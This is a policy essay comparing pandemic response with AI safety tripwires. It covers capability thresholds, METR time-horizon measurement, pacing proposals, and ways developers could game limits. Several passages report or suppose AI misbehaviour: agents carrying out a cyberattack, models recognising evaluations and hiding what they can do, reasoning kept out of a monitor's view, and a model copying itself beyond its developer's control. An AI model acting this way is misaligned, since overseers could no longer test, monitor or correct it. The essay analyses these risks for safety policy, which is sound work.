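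The institute said this result supported the Critical rating. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, so the result is evidence of their abilities, not of how safe the released versions were. The result was published almost three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to inform that decision.

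### Why thresholds are getting harder to measure

A capability threshold is useful only if tests can distinguish a model just below it from one just above it. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has tried to put AI abilities on a common scale by measuring models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

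METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted, then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's time horizon is $h$, the estimated chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half. If $\beta = 1$, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task.

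This method assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in the time horizon can partly reflect this unevenness in the scale.

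Researchers can measure the trend in AI models' time horizons better than they can measure any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the normal variation between people would shift each model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

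An error by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, could matter a great deal for a tripwire. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, so such an error would shift the estimated date of crossing a fixed time horizon by almost five months. For comparison, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it.

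The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that its collection already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. If a model passes nearly every task, its score shows that its ability is at least at a certain level, but not how far above.

Astra has come close to this point on another set of tasks, which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon on these tasks is between eight minutes and an hour. This ability is especially important for monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't see steps the model doesn't write down.

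In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest evidence on the abilities that matter most for AI research, and concluded that these were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. This is good evidence that the models still had important weaknesses, but people have to judge the quality of open-ended work, which makes it hard to turn into a precise threshold.

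Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a note of 16 November, METR reported that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from evaluations of capability, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The experiment used 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's tests of whether it would attack security systems is encouraging, but would be less so if Astra had recognised those tests as traps.

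### What outsiders can check

A good outside check can require extensive access to a company. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which one of the company's thresholds covered. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to three times as fast. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Even with unusual access, METR produced an estimate close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, with a range that included values above and below it.

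Outsiders who studied only released models could reasonably have seen less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met that month.

The declaration fits Anthropic's argument that companies will be more candid about crossing a threshold if crossing it does not force them to pause. But METR had suspected since July that the models might have crossed this one, and Anthropic knew METR was examining the question. Outside scrutiny may therefore have contributed to the declaration as much as the softer policy did.

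Readers could check only part of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the policy is meant to make safer.

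METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine that evidence.

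## Where does the comparison between a pandemic and AI hold, and where does it fail?

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over several years. By one definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had SARS to learn from and at least a month's warning from China, yet people were still dismissing the virus as "overblown" in March 2020. She doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

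Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions had taken only about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected the important decisions about AI to stretch over years. The virus did spread much faster than AI has been improving. If cases double every three days, they double 20 times in two months, a millionfold increase. AI time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so they grow by only about 40% in two months.

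However, the effect of a doubling is harder to predict for AI. Twice as many infections cause roughly twice as many deaths, whereas one more doubling of a model's time horizon might change very little or might let it carry out a whole cyberattack alone. Some decisions about AI also now take weeks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have reached the company's highest threshold.

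Krakovna's argument fits most governments, but not the few that acted early. South Korea, for example, applied what it had learned from MERS to a different virus. A later comment on her post gives mixed evidence on whether practice helps. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", and Britain and Canada banned some travellers when Omicron was already spreading at home. But the commenter thought governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus.

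### Does COVID-19 show that governments are hopeless?

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, drew a bleaker conclusion in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger without being the final catastrophe. Soares had urged people interested in AI policy to practise on pandemics, for example by campaigning against gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them. He judged that campaigners had achieved almost nothing. If governments would not ban this research after a pandemic had killed millions, he thought, they were unlikely to restrain AI, which has far more money behind it.

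Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, countered that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. Other commenters suggested that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. But the superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. A technology is easiest to ban when few people want it, and many people want AI.

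Soares's example is also poor evidence about early action, because it concerns whether governments prevent the next disaster, not whether they respond to one that has begun. Their responses in 2020 differed enormously. His verdict was also a little early. In May 2025, more than five years after the virus appeared, the White House ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research.

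A warning shot might also work by changing what developers do. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an example. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The company paused some of its training without waiting for a government to tell it to.

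### The comparison reaches the public

The comparison reached a much wider audience in February 2026 through a viral essay, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Shumer, who runs an AI company and was writing mainly about jobs, likened the moment to February 2020 and said AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase.

Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, replied that infections follow a logistic curve, which flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect:

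$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of people infected so far, $K$ is the most people the virus can ever infect, and $r$ is the initial growth rate. Coogan is right that growth flattens, but it does so too late to help anyone deciding whether to act early. When 1% of the eventual total have caught the virus, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value. His better point is that AI will affect some jobs long before others, which leaves many workers time to adjust. That is less reassuring for cyberattacks, which can do their damage within days.

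Other critics use COVID-19 as a warning against overreaction. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accused Shumer of spreading fear and added that people's panicked behaviour had been badly calibrated even for a pandemic. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argued that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. They have a point about 2021 and 2022, when some governments kept restrictions for too long, but in early 2020 the more common mistake was to act too late.

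A 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people was about right, but *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a sceptical piece from the American think tank CSIS, lists it among past panics that came to nothing. The piece contrasts the forecast with COVID-19's seven million deaths, but that is only the number that countries officially reported. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites estimates of between 19.2 and 36.3 million excess deaths.

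### What the two have in common

Pandemics and AI can both grow faster than institutions usually act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic contrasts the slow pace of politics with that of AI models, which he says went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) groups AI with public health and climate change, where growth is often nonlinear and one failure can set off others.

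In both fields, decision-makers also work from old information. Case counts lagged infections by about nine days in March 2020, and the public sees an AI model only after its developer has had time to use it and often to start on the next one. The delay makes the danger look smaller than it is.

Acting early has immediate downsides, and nobody can identify the people it saved. It also only delays the danger. In *Pandemic politics*, Buck, Geden and colleagues draw lessons from COVID-19 for another risky technology, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. They observe that the United States used the time from its spring 2020 lockdowns badly and faced a strong resurgence of the virus by summer. A pause in AI training could fail in the same way if the developer did not use it to improve safeguards.

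Krakovna noted the irony that people who dismiss a risk seem prudent while those who want to prepare for it seem to be panicking. Amodei met a harsher reaction when he called in September 2026 for companies to slow the pace of AI progress. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to form a cartel and suggested that their campaign might be an "election-season psyop". The cartel accusation is harder to dismiss than the charge of panic, because a leading AI company might benefit from rules that hold back its competitors, whereas a prime minister who closed schools in 2020 had no market share to gain. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask the company for evidence.

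### Where AI makes early action harder

**AI has had no equivalent of SARS.** *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites a Stanford University count of 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. None of these, nor the more serious incidents of 2026, killed people on the scale of SARS or forced a country to rebuild its institutions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that AI leaves less room to learn by doing, because potential harms are growing while the time to respond is shrinking. The finding that rehearsal helped South Korea therefore applies only partly to AI. South Korean officials knew from MERS that they would need a coronavirus test, whereas people planning an AI exercise today have to guess what the emergency will be.

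**Unlike a virus, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested.** Enough tests will almost certainly find a virus that is spreading. But if there is a 30% chance that a model recognises a whole set of tests and hides what it can do, running more tests from that set cannot raise the chance of catching it above 70%. The finding that broader testing reveals a threat sooner is therefore weaker for AI. Making the tests more realistic would help. Developers also have an advantage over epidemiologists, because they can run a model thousands of times and inspect its internal activity.

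AI also has no equivalent of a confirmed case. A positive test for SARS-CoV-2 meant the same thing everywhere, but *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* points out that AI harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, a model might copy part of itself outside its developer's control without being able to improve itself. Officials would struggle to say whether this was the emergency they had planned for.

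**Developers hold the most important information.** In 2020, any good laboratory could test for the virus once its genome was public, and one anaesthetist found Italy's outbreak. Outside scientists can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. Wilkinson and colleagues report that regulators mostly depend on what companies tell them or voluntarily let them examine. They estimate that the £100 million Britain's AI Safety Institute started with, for two years of work, is less than the major developers spend in a week.

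Access to warnings explained little of why some governments acted on COVID-19 before others, but it could explain a great deal with AI, because a developer may see the danger before governments do. That makes it harder for governments to act early. It may be easier for the developer, which can restrict its own model the same day.

**Stopping alone may help a rival.** A country that locked down in 2020 kept much of the benefit, whatever its neighbours did. A company that pauses bears the whole cost and removes only part of the danger. The cost-over-loss rule, $p > C/L$, shows how much this matters. If one company's pause averts only a share $s$ of the loss that a pause by every developer would avert, the rule becomes

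$$p > \frac{C}{sL}.$$

Suppose a pause that would avert the whole loss from a disaster is worth its cost to a company once the chance of disaster reaches 10%. If the pause would avert only a quarter of the loss, the chance must reach 40%. If rivals would take over the company's customers and researchers, the pause may avert almost none of the loss, and no chance of disaster would be high enough to justify it.

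That is the prisoner's dilemma Axios described, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but each has reason to keep going. It makes the finding that governments tended to follow one another less applicable to AI companies. In March 2020 a neighbour's lockdown was a reason to lock down too, but when an AI company pauses, its competitors also get a chance to overtake it. The dilemma also limits the lesson of the San Francisco Bay counties, where the most worried officials could go first and protect their own residents. Still, a company's example can raise $s$ if others follow. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's call, according to Ferguson, though agreeing is much easier than pausing.

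**Closing a border offers little protection against AI.** New Zealand could keep the virus out by closing its border. If it banned a dangerous AI model, someone abroad could still use that model to attack its hospitals' computers. The successes of New Zealand and Australia are therefore a poor guide to what one country can achieve alone against AI. Acting early on AI is harder than it was on COVID-19 for most governments, but not for the United States and China. Only a few companies train the most capable models, mostly in those two countries, whereas a new virus can emerge almost anywhere. The two governments could do more about AI at its source than any government could do about COVID-19 once the virus had reached its country.

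### Where AI makes early action easier

Shah's reply to Krakovna included another difference, which makes AI disasters easier to prevent. Governments cannot prevent every new virus from appearing, so they mostly have to limit the damage, whereas a dangerous AI model exists only if somebody builds it. He hoped that developers would study failures in weaker systems and use what they learned to prevent failures in stronger ones, which does not require the world to mobilise during a crisis.

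A developer can also stop its own work immediately. People who were already infected kept falling ill after a lockdown began, but the research runs that OpenAI paused after the July attack could do no further harm while they were off. The warning to set a trigger several doublings below the point of disaster therefore applies less strictly to training. It applies fully once a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, because nobody can then recall every copy.

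### Does reform need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, China will not let outsiders inspect its model weights, and many other countries are competing for investment. A crisis can break this deadlock because leaders have to decide quickly and find it harder to block an agreement. The financial crisis of 2007–08, for instance, led to stricter capital rules for banks around the world.

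They do not want a crisis, and they stress that a crisis produces cooperation mainly through institutions that already exist. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Their example of failure is COVID-19, which was large and urgent enough to have forced cooperation. Instead, countries disputed its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines, and few lasting international arrangements came out of it.

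The governments that acted early on COVID-19 partly support this view. Taiwan and South Korea rewrote their laws after epidemics that killed 73 people in Taiwan and 38 in South Korea. These small disasters arguably changed national institutions more than COVID-19 changed international ones. One reason may be that they exposed specific faults that a single government could fix, such as the lack of an approved test. Institutions that deal with AI might also change without a catastrophe. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* notes that the first Computer Emergency Response Team was created in response to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was not meant to do harm.

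But New Zealand and Greece acted early after watching Italy's crisis, without having had one of their own, while Canada and China acted late despite SARS. The view that only a crisis moves governments is therefore too strong, though a crisis somewhere usually helps. The European Union, California and New York also passed AI laws without waiting for a disaster, although those laws mostly require tests, reports and published plans. We can't infer much about treaties from these examples, because the governments that acted early in 2020 were deciding for their own countries.

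*Warning shots a theory* (2026) argues that governments don't need a disaster to make them act. It considers the usual historical examples misleading because politicians could safely wait for those disasters, whereas AI might kill everyone, including politicians, and might do so without a smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a threat of war. The essay's best precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded by racing to build the bomb, so the precedent gives little reason for optimism. COVID-19 also threatened politicians personally, and Boris Johnson was in intensive care two weeks after he announced Britain's lockdown. That danger had not made him act sooner, though the risk to any one leader was much smaller than the risk the essay describes.

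Even when a crisis produces reform, the reform may not last. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026), an expert on warnings says that the world is forgetting what it learned, as urgency fades and people come to see the risks as normal. South Korea's emergency route for approving tests may have lasted because officials had already practised using it for Zika.

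## How should AI tripwires be written in the light of the pandemic?

The pandemic supports nine rules for writing an AI tripwire, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Rule | Pandemic finding behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Set the level below the danger point | Known cases lagged infections by about nine days, and kept rising for as long after a government acted | Strong; the delay appeared almost everywhere researchers looked |
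| Make the first step cheap | Governments followed triggers readily for meetings and task forces, but hesitated to close shops and schools | Fairly strong; true of most of the ten triggers compared, though New York did close its schools |
| Name who acts and give them the power | Two Italian authorities each left a local lockdown to the other, and Austin could not enforce its own trigger | Moderate; Greece acted early with powers it had only just created |
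| Prepare the response beforehand | South Korea got private laboratories testing in 10 days, after taking 60 for Zika | Fairly strong; it compares a country with its own past |
| Act on "cannot rule out" | The WHO's committee waited a week for better evidence, and most governments then wasted February | Moderate; fast growth favours acting, but the 1976 swine flu campaign went too far |
| Make the response the default and any override public | German states avoided their emergency brake until a federal law imposed it | Moderate; a clear contrast, but in one country |
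| Have outsiders measure | A doctor in Codogno and a flu study in Seattle found outbreaks that official testing rules missed | Weak; a few striking cases |
| Write the exit rule | Most Australian states reopened on published vaccination targets, while New Zealand prepared too late for the end of elimination | Fairly weak; it rests mainly on the judgement of inquiries |
| Rehearse | A December 2019 exercise led South Korea to prepare the test that found its first case | Good for technical work, poor for political decisions |

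The rules depend on one another. A low trigger causes more false alarms, which people will tolerate only if the first step disrupts little. But such a mild step won't contain a real danger, so stronger steps have to be ready to follow it.

### How far below the danger point?

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every three months, a developer tests for it once a quarter, and new safeguards take two months to install. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on the day of a test. Three months pass before the next test catches it, and two more before the safeguards work. Over those five months, the ability grows by a factor of

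$$2^{5/3} \approx 3.2,$$

so the trigger belongs at about 31% of the danger level, just below a third. If $I$ is the interval between tests, $S$ the time needed to install safeguards and $T$ the doubling time, the highest safe trigger, as a share of the danger level, is

$$2^{-(I+S)/T}.$$

A developer with safeguards ready to switch on has to allow for only three months of growth, so it can set its trigger at half the danger level. If it also tests monthly, it can set the trigger at 79%. This gives companies a commercial reason to prepare, because a developer that is ready can go further before it has to act. Measurement error means the trigger must be lower. If tests might understate an ability by a factor of 2.3, the possible error in METR's time horizons, the original trigger falls from 31% to about 14%.

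The formula also assumes a steady doubling time, but AI progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. Scores on that index don't double, but if a three-month doubling time shortened in the same proportion, a model at the 31% trigger would reach the danger level in a little over two and a half months, possibly before the next quarterly test.

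A more recent change was much larger. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin that would have lasted five months at the old rate would last three weeks at the new one. Developers should therefore recalculate their margins whenever the trend changes.

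Real abilities rarely fit a doubling scale. Test scores usually start near the level of guesswork, rise quickly, and then flatten near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but progress then nearly stopped because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If 90% on such a test marked the danger level, a trigger set at a third of that level would be 30%, barely better than guessing.

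Many thresholds also describe what a model could help somebody do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If the model raised their success rate from 5% to 15%, nobody could say how close it was to enabling a catastrophe.

A developer can still keep the margin by expressing it in time. If it tests every three months and needs two months to install safeguards, it should act once it can no longer be confident that the danger is more than five months away. This requires a forecast, which may be wrong, but so does estimating the doubling time in the formula. The developer could also set the tripwire at an ability that should appear before the dangerous one, such as completing each stage of a cyberattack separately. Singapore's unlinked cases in February 2020 were a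 similar warning sign.

### What should "cannot rule out" trigger?

Developers justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk is below some limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that tests are becoming unable to show this. If that continues, companies will be unable to rule out danger in almost any new frontier model. A rule that demanded a halt whenever danger couldn't be ruled out would then stop the whole industry, and companies would probably abandon it.

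Critics of the 1976 vaccination campaign would have made the vaccine but waited to inject it, which was a better way to use weak evidence. Under the cost-over-loss rule, a danger that nobody can rule out justifies minor precautions, such as tighter security and more testing, but major ones require an estimate of how likely the danger is. OpenAI's early restrictions on Astra fit this pattern, since the company limited how staff could use the model while it kept testing.

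A waiting period makes such a step automatic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to stop AI systems from building their successors without human control. Developers would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

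Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the rule's effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates from the group's own model, with wide ranges. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

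Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. That is too short for a long laboratory trial, but Lifland also values it as practice, similar to the practice South Korea got from its Zika tests.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), describes how a similar rule could work. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which starts a waiting period, initially 10 days, that might later rise to 90. During this period, staff may use that version only for safety testing, although they may continue training it. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version to deal with one incident, for example to counter a model that is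 already causing damage. A public body must then confirm or revoke the decision.

This override is well designed because the developer cannot grant it to itself and it covers only one use. The auditor should also have to publish the reason for granting it. Deciding which models have to wait is harder. In annawang's version, a model is covered if it is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the developer makes the first judgement. A penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption would help, but the rule would still need a definition of "substantially".

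### Who acts, and with what plan?

Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. They use this scenario to show that a government needs to settle in advance who would detect the model, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult, and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down. Near Bergamo in 2020, the Italian authorities had not agreed on who was in charge.

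Their method, capability-based planning, starts from a wide range of scenarios and works out what a government would need to be able to do in each, without estimating which is most likely. A pilot covered biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, so the results are mainly illustrative. Still, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so lacking one capability could make the other 11 useless.

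Britain already does something similar for other emergencies. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment examined 23 response capabilities, and for the first time reviewers tried to find weaknesses in the assessment. But the country's main risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers extremely unlikely. An advanced AI emergency could easily be left out until there was little time to prepare.

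Capability-based planning helps a government decide what to build, but not when to use it. Isaak Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a registry of plans that would include these triggers. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

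The registry follows more of the nine rules than most proposals, but the organisations would choose their own triggers. A bond could encourage them to choose high ones, because a trigger that is never met would never cost them money. Investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds had a similar interest in conditions that were hard to meet. The panel would therefore need the power to reject a trigger that was too high. The registry also wouldn't give an agency any new authority, whereas Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside the company.

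Governments need smaller steps as well. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that if AI frightens politicians before anyone has prepared good options, they will choose blunt ones, such as shutting down a company or banning new models. Britain's rush from advice to lockdown in ten days supports his concern. He recommends preparing three kinds of pacing to use in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they can make at a time.

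The AI Futures Project has a more detailed set of domestic options. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would generally introduce them in order, choosing only one of the middle two:

1. The government temporarily bans improvements to frontier models.
2. Companies must spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish.
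3. Companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk.

They put the ban first because it is the easiest to introduce and check, and they see it as a stopgap. But it is also one of the most disruptive steps, and the pandemic suggests leaders would hesitate to take it. The second or third option would be a better first response unless the danger was already close, and the plan allows for this.

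The fourth option is their ideal, but it depends heavily on judgement. Their example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11% over a year. Assessors would have to distinguish 1% from, say, 3% for an event that has never happened, and no test can do that reliably today.

### Who should take the measurements?

Amodei's first proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), relied on embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, check whether it follows its safety commitments, and report incidents. They can examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed on its own to using embedded evaluators and has since begun working with them.

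Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the company does, they depend on it, and if they earn far less than its staff, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result could resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

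Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators, which would meet part of this objection but would not settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next. Germany's emergency brake worked partly because a national health agency published the case numbers, and no state could withhold them. An equivalent for AI would be evaluators whose access and salaries did not depend on the company's goodwill.

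Computing power may be easier for outsiders to check than ability or risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use all their computing power and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, and a regulator could cap that share. They accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

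In their summary of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven research by about a year. The proposal would begin with disclosure alone, an easy first step that would also test the auditors before much depended on them.

### Can developers game the thresholds?

Companies will look for ways round any limit that costs them money. A recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how they might do it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the $i$-th token that actually appeared in a test text, its loss over $n$ tokens is

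$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know which.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an obvious way to evade such a limit. A company could build an extremely capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would make its loss infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes to the training data or method might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research.

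Companies could also improve their models in ways that loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised this problem in his reply to Pachocki in December 2026. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

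The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, although GPT-4o scored only 127. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's published figures, though the models were almost three years apart. A tripwire based only on loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

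Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Using several measures would make gaming harder, provided that reaching any one of them is enough. The pandemic bonds required every condition to hold, so the slowest one set the date of payment. A tripwire should do the opposite. If signal $i$ is first met on day $t_i$, the response should begin on day

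$$t = \min(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k).$$

A company would then have to hide its progress on every measure. The disadvantage is more false alarms. If each of four independent signals has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 19%. That rate is acceptable for extra testing, but a long halt should require stronger evidence.

Definitions can also be written to discourage gaming. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work towards a cap on capabilities research than let useful capabilities research escape it. Companies would then gain less by relabelling their projects.

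The objection that thresholds can be gamed is strongest against companies that grade themselves. But it doesn't show that these companies would be safer with no thresholds, because a vague promise to be careful is even easier to evade. Similarly, Larsen and colleagues consider loss harder to game than a company's own written argument that its model is safe. They support a limit on loss as one part of a larger system whose rules change as auditors find new tricks.

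### What if nobody agrees where the danger begins?

Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether. This has experimental support. In some games modelled on climate change, players contribute to a common fund that needs a certain amount to prevent a disaster. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites evidence that cooperation collapses when players don't know what that amount is, even if they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. Each player becomes less confident that the others will contribute enough.

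AI developers are in a similar position, and some can't even measure progress the same way. Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This gives its models a lower loss per token, so a direct comparison would make them look closer to the limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test set, and measuring loss per character would remove much of the remaining difference.

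Uncertainty about danger is harder to remove, but developers can agree on when to act without agreeing on where the danger begins. Germany based its first threshold on how many contacts local health offices could trace, so its leaders didn't need to know the exact incidence at which hospitals would fail. AI developers could similarly base a limit on what their monitors can handle. A waiting period reduces the problem further because it applies to every major advance, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous.

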